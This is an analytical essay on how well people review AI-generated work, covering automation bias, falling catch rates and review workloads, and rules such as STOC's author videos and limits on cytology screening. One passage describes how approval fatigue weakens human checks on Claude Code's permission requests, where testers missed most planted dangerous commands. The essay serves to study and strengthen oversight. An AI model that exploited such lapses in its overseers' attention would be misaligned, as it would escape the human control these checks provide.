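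In three X-ray experiments, each run by a scientist and a team of AI agents, the scientist caught 12, 12 and 26 percent of the subordinate agents' errors, according to *Auditable Human-Agent Teams for Autonomous X-ray Experimentation* (2026). These figures are lower than the programmers' but aren't comparable with them, because other agents were also looking for errors and may have found some first. The agents often diagnosed problems from code and logs, while the scientist checked whether the results made physical sense. Even a low catch rate is useful if the person finds kinds of errors that the software misses.

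In ordinary software projects, a person may never review the code an AI agent submits. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026) examined 33,596 code changes that AI agents had submitted to popular projects. Of these, 84 percent had either no recorded review or only a review by other AI agents, though maintainers may have read some of them without leaving a comment.

An engineer reviewing drawings has to notice that a connection looks wrong, as a dermatologist notices a rash, and can then check the suspicion by calculation, as a programmer can test code. Engineers usually have hours or days for a review and a license to lose, which the programmers did not. Those differences should raise the catch rate, but measuring the increase would require planting errors in drawings and counting how many engineers find them.

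### Automation bias in experienced reviewers

Experience reduces automation bias but doesn't eliminate it. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes the clearest older evidence, an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggested ratings they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from 82 to 46 percent among very experienced readers and from 80 to 20 percent among inexperienced ones.

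Pathologists using AI have also missed cancers that they could find without it. In *Exploring the risks of over-reliance on AI in diagnostic pathology*, eight AI-assisted reviews of 115 cases produced 35 missed diagnoses, and the model was also wrong in 19 of these. Those 19 misses came from six difficult cases. In four of the six, pathologists had recognized the cancer when they reviewed the slides unassisted, so lack of knowledge can't explain all the misses.

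The bias also affects where people look. Diagnostic Imaging (2026) reports on an eye-tracking study of mammography by Taib and colleagues, in which radiologists coped well when the AI flagged something harmless. A "clean" result was more dangerous because it could lead them to search less. This makes sense because a false alarm gives the radiologist a specific spot to check, while a missed tumor does not.

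Programmers can narrow their search in a similar way. Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues (2024), in *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews*, had 29 developers, nearly all working professionals, review programs that contained planted problems. Those who started from a review written by ChatGPT kept 89 percent of the issues it raised and tended to stay on the lines it had flagged. Together they commented on 371 different lines, compared with 484 for the developers who started without a review.

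Reviewers who look mainly at what the AI shows them will have trouble catching its many omissions. *First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2025) tested AI systems on requests for advice that general physicians send to specialists. More than 80 percent of the severe errors were things the AI should have recommended and didn't. The groundwater plans in NSPE's Case 24-2 were also missing safety features.

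Automation bias is the best-supported explanation for why expert reviewers miss errors, at least in medicine. There is less evidence on expert programmers. Only seven participants in Dissanayake and colleagues' study called themselves advanced.

### When errors are rare

The experiments contained far more errors than a good AI system would produce. In one arm of the Pakistani trial, half the recommendations were wrong, and in the programming experiment, the agent's first attempt was wrong on four of every six tasks. If reviewers become less watchful when errors are rare, they will be worse at catching them at work than in the laboratory.

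*Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (2026) found that people who label images missed a larger share of the targets as the targets became rarer. In one experiment, when 10 percent of the images contained a target, individuals missed more than half of the targets.

This can happen even to someone who reasons well. Suppose an odd-looking detail is five times as common in flawed drawings as in sound ones. If half of all drawings are flawed, a drawing with that detail has an 83 percent chance of being flawed. If one in 100 is flawed, the chance is only about 5 percent. When flaws are that rare, a reviewer who learns to let the detail pass will usually be right, but will also approve the flawed drawings that have it.

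Adding reviewers doesn't necessarily help. If three people each independently miss 60 percent of the errors, about 65 percent will get past a majority vote. If any one of them could block the work, only about 22 percent would get through, but more sound work would be blocked too.

Experts seem less prone to this. In *Effects of prevalence and feedback in the identification of blast cells*, medical professionals and novices sorted blood cells as normal or abnormal. Both groups missed more abnormal cells when these were rare, but the effect was smaller among the professionals. It also shrank or disappeared in both groups when they got no feedback on their answers. Many people who approve AI work rarely hear whether they were right, so the effect may be weaker for them than for the image labelers. Neither study involved reviewing AI output, so the rarity of errors is a less certain explanation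 than automation bias.

Dissanayake and colleagues found a hint that programmers' attention depends on how recently they saw a failure. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent errors that came immediately after a task with a visible failure, but 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. Only six people were in the second situation, so the true difference could be much smaller.

### Fluent text and apparent evidence

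In *Why reviewing AI-generated code is devilishly hard*, Spinellis argues that an experienced reviewer can often spot a human programmer's mistake by thinking differently from its author. He thinks AI-written code is harder to check because a language model generates whatever is most likely to come next, so even its faulty code looks plausible. *Augmentation or erosion?* considers a similar worry, that confident language makes doctors accept more than they should, but the review found no study that had tested this directly.

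Chanda and colleagues came close to testing it with citations. They asked physicians to judge whether each source supported the AI's answer, regardless of whether they thought the answer was right. When a physician had been right and the AI wrong, the physician kept the right answer in 23 of 25 cases if none of the sources seemed to support the AI's answer, but in only 8 of 23 if at least one did.

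The difference is large, but the researchers did not assign supportive citations at random. Physicians who already doubted their own answers may have more readily seen the sources as supportive. It is also reasonable for a physician to change an answer that a medical text appears to contradict. An engineer might similarly drop a correct objection because the AI cites a real clause of the building code that doesn't apply to that building.

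A plausible account of the work can have a similar effect. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports studies in which people checked answers an AI agent had found on the web. Those who accepted a wrong answer often justified their decision by saying the agent had followed a reasonable process.

### Loss of skill

An experiment that lasts an hour cannot show whether years of relying on AI make people worse at the work they review. The physicians in *Investigating the Potential Effects of Medical AI Systems on Physician Autonomy* named loss of skill as a possible risk, though most did not fear losing their autonomy. In an interview with Dissanayake and colleagues, a graduate student reported getting rusty at coding from generating everything with AI. These are expectations and impressions, and they could overstate or understate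 the loss of skill.

If reviewers lost skill, they would probably catch fewer errors, since the advanced programmers fixed more than three times as large a share of the silent errors as the beginners did. A direct test for such a loss would measure how well the same professionals work without AI before and after a long period of using it. North Carolina expects engineers to be able to reproduce AI results without AI, which would make a decline easier to notice.

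### Reviewers who do well

Some specialists handle wrong AI output much better. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports a trial in which the AI's prediction was wrong in 120 of 5,264 observations, or about 2 percent. The AI's error led pathologists to a wrong answer in only 12 of those 120. They did not necessarily catch the other 108 errors, because they might have got some of those cases wrong with or without the AI.

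Reviewers can benefit even from an assistant that is less accurate than they are. In *External validation of an artificial intelligence tool for fracture detection in children*, radiologists were better than the AI at finding fractures in children with osteogenesis imperfecta, a condition that makes bones brittle, and they did better still with its help. When they changed a decision to match the AI's, the change was usually correct. They apparently took its answers as a prompt to look again, then judged for themselves.

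The trial in *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* also provides some reassuring evidence from ordinary practice. Researchers could not reliably tell the notes physicians wrote with a chatbot's assistance from those written without it, so the physicians were probably not copying the chatbot's assessments. This doesn't show whether they noticed its errors.

These reviewers probably did well partly because they could all check the AI against something it had not produced, such as a slide, an X-ray or a patient. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports that people defer to an algorithm more as its output becomes harder to verify independently. A structural engineer who has the soil report and the site survey is in a better position to check an AI's drawings than one who has only the drawings.

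### When the AI is more accurate than the reviewer

The physicians in Chanda and colleagues' study improved with AI, but the AI alone would have done better. It was right in 644 of 736 decisions (87.5 percent), while the physicians who had seen its answers were right in 82.6 percent. They corrected 31 of its errors but gave wrong final answers in 67 cases where it had been right.

Whether review improves on the AI alone depends on three quantities. Let *e* be the share of the AI's answers that are wrong, *c* the share of those that the reviewer corrects, and *f* the share of right answers that the reviewer replaces with wrong ones. Review reduces the number of errors only if

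e × c > (1 − e) × f.

For the dermatology questions, *e* was 12.5 percent, *c* was 34 percent and *f* was about 10 percent. The physicians therefore corrected 4 percent of all answers and spoiled 9 percent. The condition becomes harder to meet as AI improves. If the AI were wrong only 1 percent of the time and reviewers still corrected 34 percent of its errors, review would add more errors than it removed if reviewers spoiled more than about one right answer in 290.

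Other studies have found the same shortfall. Wu and colleagues had 101 general physicians in the United States write treatment plans, some with the AI model GPT-5.4 and some without AI. The physicians did better with AI but still scored below many AI systems working alone. They often left out good recommendations the AI had given them. If they had added all of its recommendations to their own plans, the combined plans would have scored higher than either the physicians' or the AI's, so the physicians knew things the AI had missed.

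Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) report in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* that radiologists also gave AI predictions too little weight, and that the predictions did not improve their performance on average. This is compatible with the evidence on automation bias, because a person who has difficulty telling whether AI is right can trust it too much when it is wrong and too little when it is right.

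Even when an AI is very accurate, human approval identifies who answers for the result, but that is no reason to let the person change it. A better reason is that people often know things the AI doesn't. Agarwal and colleagues found that radiologists did improve when they received contextual information about the patient. An engineer who has visited a site may know that the parking lot floods every spring, even if no file mentions it.

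Average accuracy also treats all errors alike. AI Frontiers' *How AI Can Degrade Human Performance in High-Stakes Settings* warns that average gains from working with AI can mask rare but severe failures. Conversely, a reviewer who rejects ten sound beams for every weak one lowers the average but may save lives, since an unnecessarily thick beam costs money and a weak one can collapse. That argument fails if the reviewer's replacements are sometimes unsafe. It is stronger when the reviewer can send a design back for another check instead of replacing it, because a mistaken objection then causes only a delay.

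### What raises catch rates

A common recommendation is that reviewers form their own judgment before they see the AI's. Tufano and colleagues suggest this order for code review because developers who saw the AI's review first stayed so close to it, but they did not test the suggestion. The physicians in Chanda and colleagues' study did answer first, and they still gave up 17 of the 48 correct answers that the AI contradicted. They might have done worse if they had seen the AI's answer first, but the study had no such group.

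*AI Consilium* (2026) summarizes a randomized trial that compared AI as a first opinion with AI as a second opinion. Doctors did better with either than with conventional resources, and the collaboration did not clearly beat the AI alone. So the evidence for having reviewers answer before they see the AI's answer is weak. But answering first does record what the reviewer thought independently. The fall in the dermatologists' accuracy on the AI's errors, from 52 to 34 percent, could be calculated only because they had answered first.

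Practice with feedback looks more promising. After three tasks, Dissanayake and colleagues showed participants how well their solutions had performed. The share of silent errors that participants fixed then rose from 28 to 51 percent. Participants were no more likely to run extra checks, but more of their checks were relevant and they interpreted the results better. The study can't separate the effect of feedback from that of practice, and participants may have realized that the researchers were planting errors.

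Explanations have a poor record of helping people catch AI errors. *AI Consilium* describes an experiment by Jabbour and colleagues in which systematically biased AI advice made clinicians less accurate, and visual explanations did not eliminate the effect. Better displays don't necessarily help either. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues designed an interface that listed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. The 12 participants found errors faster with it but were not meaningfully more accurate, and when they missed an error, they were more confident that the answer was right.

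Labeling work as AI-generated makes people spend longer on it. In *Same Scrutiny, More Time*, Khojah, Gomes de Oliveira Neto and colleagues (2026) told 32 software practitioners that an AI had written some of the code they were shown, although people had written all of it. The participants looked at the labeled code for up to 60 percent longer, but their eye movements suggested that they read it no more thoroughly. In real projects, reviewers exchange 11.8 percent more rounds of comments on AI-generated code than on human-written code, according to *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* (2026). Neither figure measures whether people find more errors in work they believe is AI-generated.

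A second AI can check the first. Wu and colleagues found that combining models from different companies worked better than having one company's models review their own answers, probably because different models make partly different mistakes. The combinations did best when a strong model reviewed last.

When a person still makes the final decision, the errors they catch depend partly on how good the AI review is. The ChatGPT reviews that Tufano and colleagues used in 2024 identified an average of 42 percent of the planted problems. Developers who started from these reviews reported a median of 50 percent, the same as developers who worked without them. The researchers also wrote reviews that identified every planted problem and told developers that an AI had produced them. Developers given these reviews usually reported all the problems, but they took no less time than those who worked alone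 because they still had to check each comment against the code.

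## What happens when AI output grows faster than review time

Most of those experiments gave each reviewer a small, fixed number of items. At work, AI output can keep growing while the reviewer's hours stay fixed. An example with invented figures shows how this affects the number of errors that get through.

### A reviewer with 30 hours a week

Suppose an engineer has 30 hours a week for checking drawings, and a proper check of one set takes 6 hours. She can properly check 5 sets a week. Her firm then starts using AI and sends her 50 sets a week. If she divides her time equally, each set gets 36 minutes.

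Assume that each set contains 4 errors and that her catch rate depends on how long she spends on it:

catch rate = 1 − exp(−t/2.6),

where t is the number of hours per set. Under this formula, each extra minute finds the same fraction of the errors that remain, so she finds errors quickly at first and more slowly later. The last column of the table shows what happens if the firm switches to an AI that makes a tenth as many errors.

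| | 5 sets a week | 50 sets a week | 50 sets from a better AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Review time per set | 6 hours | 36 minutes | 36 minutes |
| Errors per set before review | 4 | 4 | 0.4 |
| Catch rate | 90% | 21% | 21% |
| Errors removed per set | 3.6 | 0.82 | 0.08 |
| Errors missed per set | 0.40 | 3.2 | 0.32 |
| Errors missed per week | 2 | 159 | 16 |

With the first AI, missed errors rise from about 2 to about 159 a week, because there are ten times as many sets and each has eight times as many missed errors. The engineer also finds more errors, about 41 a week compared with 18 before, so a manager who counted only those would think her productivity had more than doubled.

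With the better AI, each set ends up with slightly fewer errors than when she spent 6 hours on it, but her review now removes only about one error in every 12 sets. If she signed everything without reading it, the average set would have 0.40 errors, the same as after a careful check of the original AI's work. A client who judged her review by how the buildings turned out would see no decline, even though the low error count was almost entirely due to the AI, so good outcomes do not show that sign-off is working.

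Clients may reasonably care more about safe buildings than about who made them safe. If the AI is that reliable, the firm could drop most of the review and be open about it. The danger is that the firm keeps relying on a review it barely does. If the AI went back to making 4 errors a set on an unfamiliar type of building, more than 3 of them would get through.

### How the result depends on the assumed curve

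The formula is an assumption, and other plausible formulas give different results. Suppose the engineer needs an hour to understand a building before she can find any errors, and still catches 90 percent in 6 hours. In 36 minutes she would find nothing, so all 200 errors would get through. If half the errors were obvious enough to find in 36 minutes, about 100 would get through. Either way, far more errors would get through than the original 2.

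The curve also affects how she should spend her time. Under the first formula, the early minutes on each set are the most productive, so she finds 41 errors by spreading her time over all 50 sets and only 18 by checking 5 sets fully. If she needs an hour to get started on each set, she finds nothing by spreading her time over all 50. She still finds 18 errors by checking 5 sets fully, and about 24 by spending 3 hours on each of 10 sets. An engineer who supervised the design from the start has already spent that first hour.

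The example leaves out automation bias and reviewers' tendency to miss errors when errors are rare. Both could lower the catch rate for the better AI below 21 percent.

### A company that doubled its output

The best field evidence on review capacity comes from software. A developer submits a change to a program as a pull request, and another developer usually approves it before someone merges it into the main version. In June 2025, the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company set a goal of using AI to double the number of merged pull requests per engineer within a year. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) examines the records of 802 of the company's developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026.

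Developers started using AI in different months, so the researchers compared the change in each developer's output with the change among colleagues whose AI use stayed the same in those months. This removes the effect of anything that changed everyone's output equally, such as a holiday or pressure from the new target. It can't rule out that some developers took up AI just as they were changing how they worked in other ways.

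Active developers submitted an average of 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026. By one estimate, AI use accounts for an increase of roughly 50 percent, most of which came gradually as developers used the tools more. The median pull request also grew from 35 lines to 61, whereas it would have shrunk if developers had just split up their work to meet a target.

Over the same period, the company's total pull requests grew 3.1 times, but the number of reviewers grew only 1.5 times. Pull requests per reviewer therefore doubled, and the company changed how it reviewed them.

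| Share of pull requests with | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| A written comment from a human reviewer | 39% | 21% |
| An automated AI review | 19% | 84% |

For every 100 pull requests before the increase, there were about 310 after. At these percentages, the number with a human reviewer's comment rose from 39 to about 65, and the number with no human review rose from 11 to about 99. The company did more human review than before, but it also merged far more code that no second person had approved.

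The median reviewer still commented on about three pull requests a month, while approvals without comment roughly doubled. Comments should have increased with the workload unless the code reaching reviewers was cleaner than before, perhaps because AI reviewers had already found some of the problems, or reviewers were reading it less carefully.

Automated reviews can hide a decline like this. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026) warns that bot comments can make review effort look greater than it is unless researchers count them separately. Review bots wrote about half of all comments at this company, and He and colleagues excluded those comments from the human counts.

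Review also slowed for a time. Before the increase, the slowest tenth of pull requests with a human comment took more than about 63 hours from first draft to merge. That figure peaked near 114 hours and was still about 73 in 2026. The company's overall delays fell sooner because a smaller share of its pull requests received human comments.

### What the revert rate shows

Developers can revert, or undo, a merged change that causes trouble. At this company, the share of pull requests that were reverts fell slightly. A large, sudden increase in bad code would probably have raised that share, so this is reasonable evidence that quality did not collapse.

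A constant revert rate is much weaker evidence that quality stayed the same. Developers revert a change only if they notice a problem and decide that undoing the change is the best fix. They may not discover a security hole for years, and code that is hard to maintain may never be reverted. A constant rate also allows the number of bad changes to grow. If pull requests increase 3.1 times, reverts do too.

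Developers can also repair a faulty change instead of undoing it. He and colleagues estimate that, at the level of AI use in April 2026, developers submitted 2.6 times as many bug fixes as before, compared with 1.8 times as many pull requests overall. The researchers could not tell whether these fixes repaired new AI-written code or old defects. In the week after merging an AI-written change, developers were about 5 percentage points more likely to submit a bug fix, and about 5 points more likely to submit a new feature. This suggests that they were doing more work of both kinds rather than spending unusually long on repairs.

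Even a perfect count of defects would not explain why quality had held up. The AI may have written better code, or the automated reviewers may have caught the errors that human reviewers used to catch. The human reviews may also never have caught many serious errors, in which case dropping them did little harm. Planting errors in a few pull requests before and after the change would have helped distinguish these explanations.

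This was one company, with unlimited AI budgets and many new projects, and it had set a public target. A company with older code or tighter budgets might have had less extra output to review.

### More code than finished software

*Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026), a much larger study, suggests that AI increases early work more than finished work. It examined more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code. The study matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active developer from the same week a year earlier and compared how their output changed.

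With all three generations of AI tools, from autocomplete to agents that work alone, developers' commits (saved bundles of code changes) rose by 180 percent, the number of projects they worked on by 50 percent, and releases of finished software by 30 percent. Eastwood's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* reports that the researchers did not calculate an effect on releases for the most autonomous agents, which cannot release software themselves, so these figures aren't quite comparable. The comparison is cleaner for agents that work alongside a developer, which increased lines of code by 741 percent, pull requests by 65 percent and releases by 20 percent.

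Demirer and colleagues explain the gap with a model in which each stage of production combines the previous stage's output with human effort, including review. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between the two, which means that extra code is a poor replacement for human effort. If AI multiplies the code that reaches a stage by A, and people do the same amount of work there as before, the stage's output is multiplied by

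[θA^(−3) + (1 − θ)]^(−1/3).

θ measures how much the stage's output depends on the code it receives. When θ is 0.5, a 1 percent increase in code initially raises output by half a percent. Doubling the code raises output by 21 percent, and an unlimited amount would raise it by only 26 percent.

The study did not measure review separately from the other human work a release requires, such as deciding what to build, testing it and judging when it is ready. Some of the gap may not come from a bottleneck, since developers might save more small changes before each release. In four major app marketplaces, the number of new apps rose but total use of new apps did not, so a shortage of useful ideas or interested customers may also have held developers back.

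In the model, AI output is useless until a person reviews it. At the company that He and colleagues studied, however, about a third of pull requests had no human review by the end. When review capacity runs out, work can wait for a reviewer or go ahead without one. A company will notice the delay if work waits, but it may see no sign of trouble if it doesn't.

### What reviewers say about their workload

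Newman, Bird and colleagues (2026), in *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices*, surveyed 2,590 developers at a large software company and interviewed 24 others. Each question about changes since AI-written code arrived went to only some respondents. Of those asked, 56 percent found it harder to keep up with the volume and pace of reviews, and 22 percent found it easier. Forty-seven percent said reviews were now more often less thorough than they wanted, and 19 percent said this happened less often. One interviewee said of colleagues that "they want an approval, they don't want a review."

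AI has also made it harder for reviewers to decide where to look. One interviewee used to review less rigorously when a colleague had a record of writing code that worked. Now he gives every pull request the scrutiny he would give an intern's code, because he can't tell how much of the work the colleague did. Among respondents, 49 percent said authors had become less able to explain their changes, while 26 percent said they had become more able.

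Most respondents who used AI for reviewing thought it had improved the quality and speed of their reviews. But they reported slightly more difficulty keeping up with the volume than respondents who didn't use it, perhaps because overloaded reviewers are more likely to use AI.

These are developers' impressions, and only about 9 percent of those invited took part. People struggling with reviews may have been more willing to answer. Still, the responses fit the records that He and colleagues examined at a different company.

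### How often people approve an agent's requests

AI agents can require many smaller approvals. Claude Code, a coding agent from the AI company Anthropic, can ask its user for permission before it runs a command. Users approve 97 percent of these requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve.

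Most of the commands are probably safe. Users also reject 39 percent of the plans that Claude Code proposes, so they don't approve everything automatically. But they may reject a plan because it isn't what they wanted, and that is easier to notice than a dangerous command.

To test users' attention more directly, Anthropic gave 1,053 paid testers a coding task and replaced one permission request in each session with a request to run a clearly dangerous command. 143 testers (13.6 percent) refused it. Testers caught about 17 percent of the dangerous commands early in a session, but about 5 percent after 50 or more requests.

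An automated check blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89 percent. People caught only 6 of the 116 it missed. Requiring both checks would therefore have interrupted people a great many times while raising the share blocked only from 89.0 to 89.6 percent.

The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than ordinary users. Anthropic also used the results to justify replacing most permission requests with the automated check, though it still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. The exact catch rate may not apply elsewhere, but its fall during a session is a good reason to be careful about adding approvals, since requests to approve harmless commands could make users less attentive to dangerous ones.

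Users can also avoid the requests altogether. They started a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions with the permission checks turned off. An organization that requires more approvals than people will tolerate may end up with fewer real checks.

### The choices that remain

When an organization has more work than its reviewers can check, it can slow production, review each item less deeply, review fewer items, add reviewers or let machines do some of the reviewing. The table applies these choices to the engineer with 50 sets of drawings a week, using the original formula. The last row assumes an AI reviewer first removes four-fifths of the errors and the engineer then catches her usual 21 percent of the rest.

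| Choice | Sets released a week | Hours of human review | Errors missed with the first AI | Errors missed with the better AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Produce only 5 sets | 5 | 30 | 2 | 0.2 |
| Check every set for 36 minutes | 50 | 30 | 159 | 16 |
| Check 5 sets fully and release the rest unchecked | 50 | 30 | 182 | 18 |
| Hire nine more reviewers | 50 | 300 | 20 | 2 |
| Add an AI reviewer | 50 | 30 | 32 | 3 |

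The licensing rules imply that an engineer should slow production if she has no time to check the work, since she may not seal it unchecked. But 45 sets a week then have to wait, and some of those buildings may be badly needed.

Some open-source software projects limit what reaches their reviewers. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (Rahman, Alam and colleagues, 2026) cites a study that found AI policies in 118 of 1,000 popular projects. About three-quarters of those policies required human involvement. In the paper's own survey of 239 practitioners, respondents were more willing to review AI-written changes that were limited in scope, came with evidence of testing and had a person who would answer for them later. Requiring these things moves some work back to the submitter, so it also slows production.

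Reviewing less deeply is the easiest choice because nobody has to announce it. Reviewers check a little less before each signature, as the overcommitted chief engineer did in BER Case 86-2. If reviewers find the most errors in the first few minutes, checking many sets briefly can be a better use of limited time than checking a few fully.

Reviewing fewer items is more honest if the organization leaves the rest unsigned. In the example, this misses more errors than a quick look at everything. The engineer can catch more errors by choosing the riskiest sets, and a random sample would help her estimate the error rate in the others. He and colleagues recommend that companies decide in advance which pull requests may go ahead without human review and keep track of the code that people no longer check. Construction drawings that legally need a seal can't go ahead without human review.

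Adding reviewers keeps both the output and the depth of review, but in the example the firm needs ten engineers where it had one. Those engineers may also be hard to find, since a US engineering license usually requires four years of experience. The supply could shrink if AI takes over the work that junior staff learn from. In the survey by Newman and colleagues, 62 percent said their exchanges with authors during review felt less like mentoring opportunities than before.

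AI companies are increasingly automating code review. OpenAI automatically reviews every internal pull request. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, AI wrote more than 80 percent of the code the company merged as of May 2026, and an automated reviewer reads proposed changes before they merge. Anthropic estimates that this reviewer would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on its website, all of which had escaped the checks in use at the time. The company still expects human review to become the bottleneck if people can't keep up with the code its AI writes.

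Machine review is also spreading to scientific papers, where reviewers are similarly scarce. Kostakos (2026), in *Ignore the Writing*, points out that one author can generate more plausible-looking papers in a weekend than a committee can read in a reviewing cycle. *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (2026) describes a trial of AI reviews at a major AI conference. About 54 percent of the authors and reviewers who responded found the AI reviews useful, but 49 percent thought the reviews missed points that a human would probably have caught.

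One team at OpenAI has made human review optional. *Harness engineering* (Lopopolo, 2026) describes how three engineers, later seven, used AI agents to write about a million lines of code in five months. People's time for testing became the bottleneck, so the team gave almost all of the reviewing to other agents. The engineers spent every Friday cleaning up poor AI-written code until they automated much of that work too.

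Lopopolo justifies letting changes through with few checks by arguing that "corrections are cheap, and waiting is expensive". That is sensible for an early version of a program whose users can report a bug and get a fix the same day, but not for a concrete column that has already set. Correcting drawings also costs little until construction starts, so a firm could let AI agents revise and review a design many times and save the full human check for the version that goes to the contractor, as long as an engineer had made or approved the main decisions along the way.

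## Rules that could keep approval of AI work meaningful

Several fields already have rules to stop people from approving more than they can understand or check. A computer science conference makes authors explain their papers on video. US law limits how many slides a cancer screener may examine in a day, and airports test baggage screeners with fake weapons. Utah is letting an AI prescribe acne treatments while doctors review a shrinking share of its decisions. Only some of these rules concern AI, but all protect part of what engineers call responsible charge.

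### Explaining the work

The Symposium on Theory of Computing (STOC) is a leading conference in theoretical computer science, where a committee of 99 researchers chooses the papers that authors present. According to STOC's *Explaining the New Policies*, AI tools now let people write papers on important open problems without understanding the problems or the field. The committee feared that such authors would flood it with submissions and give talks without being able to answer basic questions.

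STOC's call for papers for its 2027 conference limits each author to five submissions. All authors must be human, and they are fully responsible for what they submit. They may use AI but must disclose any substantive use. At least one author must also record a 20-to-30-minute talk on the paper's main results and the ideas behind its proofs, or the paper counts as withdrawn. Under STOC's *Author Video Instructions*, AI may help prepare the slides, but a visible author must give the talk.

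Florida and California ask engineers to explain their decisions, usually only after a complaint, while STOC asks every author before accepting a paper. Nobody can interrupt a video, so an author could rehearse a script that AI wrote, much as an engineer could study finished plans before a board's interview. In Computational Complexity's *The New STOC Rules for the AI Era* (2026), the computer scientist Lance Fortnow predicts that reviewers would easily recognize such a script. He also thinks that faking a whole video of an author is too expensive for now, but that may soon change.

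A short live conversation would be harder to fake, because the reviewer could ask why the proof needs a particular assumption or what happens without it. Ten minutes for each of the 1,665 papers on STOC's list of submissions would take the 99 committee members a little under three hours each, not counting the work of arranging the calls. Even a good conversation would not prove that the paper is correct, because an author can understand the main idea of a proof and still overlook a mistake on page 40.

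Reviewers do not have to watch the videos. If one person watched each 25-minute talk, the committee would spend about 700 hours, or seven hours per member. But reviewers may reject a paper for a poor talk without considering the paper's technical merits, which is hard to reconcile with the committee's statement that it mainly evaluates the paper. Fortnow worries that the policy will hurt authors who are not native speakers of English. It would be fairer to treat a poor talk as a reason to question the authors.

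Making a video also takes authors time. Huiberts spent half a week on a polished one for the previous conference (*The STOC Video*, 2026), though STOC accepts a plain Zoom recording, which might take a few hours. Fortnow thinks some added friction is useful because it makes generating a paper from a few prompts less attractive. The extra work is a small burden for someone who has spent a year on one theorem, but it adds up for someone submitting five papers that AI wrote last week.

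STOC's limit of five submissions per author has not kept the total down. The conference received about 800 papers in each of the two previous years and listed 1,665 just after the November 2026 deadline. The committee had expected 1,200 to 1,600, or perhaps many more without new rules. Some authors may have withdrawn papers since then, because the videos were due two weeks later. The increase doesn't show that the limit had no effect, since nobody knows how many papers would have come in without it. But the limit doesn't control the number of authors. If 3,000 researchers each used their full allowance, with three authors to a paper, they could submit 5,000 papers.

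The limit can also exclude good work. Fortnow points out that it may hurt students with an active advisor, since an advisor already on five papers cannot be on another student's paper. The committee calls all of these rules experiments. It will not announce its decisions until February 2027, and it will then need to compare the conference talks with those of earlier years to learn whether authors understand their papers better.

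### Limits on how much one person may approve

STOC limits how much each author produces. Another option is to limit how much each reviewer checks, as US laboratories do in cervical cancer screening, where a trained screener looks through a microscope for abnormal cells. Most slides are normal, and if the screener misses abnormal cells, the patient may not find out for years. Errors in good AI work can be similarly rare and slow to surface.

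The federal rule, 42 CFR 493.1274, limits each person to 100 slides in 24 hours. A screener must take at least eight hours to examine that many, an average of at least 4.8 minutes per slide. Someone who screens for only part of the day has a proportionally lower limit, as Gagnon explains in *Introduction to Semi-Automated Cytology Workload* (2012). The Wadsworth Center (2026), New York State's public health laboratory, counts only the hours spent examining slides, not breaks or other duties.

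The 100 slides are a maximum, and laboratories must not use the number as a target. The laboratory's technical supervisor must also set a limit for each screener based on that person's performance, and reassess it at least every six months. Part of the evidence comes from rescreening, in which a second qualified person reexamines at least 10 percent of the cases that the screener called negative. Positive cases get further attention anyway, but without rescreening, a careless screener's mistakes in negative cases would stay hidden.

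A similar limit would make shallow approval of AI work much easier to prove. If California let each doctor sign at most 40 insurance denials a day, an auditor could catch a doctor who signed 1,000 and would not have to show that the doctor had failed to read any particular file. A limit also protects the time for final review, which is one of the conditions of responsible charge, though a doctor could still use that time badly.

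Automation made the slide limit harder to apply. Some machines photograph a slide and select the areas most likely to contain abnormal cells. A screener who looks only at those areas and finds nothing may count it as half a slide, according to CAP Today's *Cytology screening limits, by the numbers*. A screener who sees something abnormal must examine the whole slide, which then counts as one and a half. If one slide in ten needs the full examination, the average slide counts as 0.6, so a limit of 100 allows about 166 slides a day.

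These weights give the screener a reason not to look further. Calling a doubtful slide negative counts as half a slide toward the daily limit, while investigating it counts as one and a half. The screener also never sees an abnormal cell outside the areas the machine selected. Similarly, someone who approves AI work from a summary doesn't see problems the summary leaves out.

The official guidance allows a higher limit for some automated devices if the manufacturer's product insert states one, but the limit stays at 100 for slides that a person must examine in full. According to a review in CAP Today, the limits for machine-assisted screening are "certainly too high" for most screeners, because those who use the time saved to examine more slides miss more, which cancels out the sensitivity gained from imaging. Roberson (2012) told a federal advisory committee that the 100-slide limit predates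 automated screening.

A limit for AI approvals would need the same kind of revision. Regulators should set it by measuring how many errors people catch at different speeds, and should repeat the measurements whenever a new tool changes the task. The company selling the tool should not set the limit, because the tool will be easier to sell if each reviewer can approve more.

Rescreening is meant to show when a screener's limit is too high, but it works only if the second person finds what the first one missed. Gill (2012) argues in *Automated Cytology Workload* that the worse the rescreening is, the better the original screening appears. A laboratory that finds few errors can conclude that its screeners are excellent, and it has little incentive to look for another explanation.

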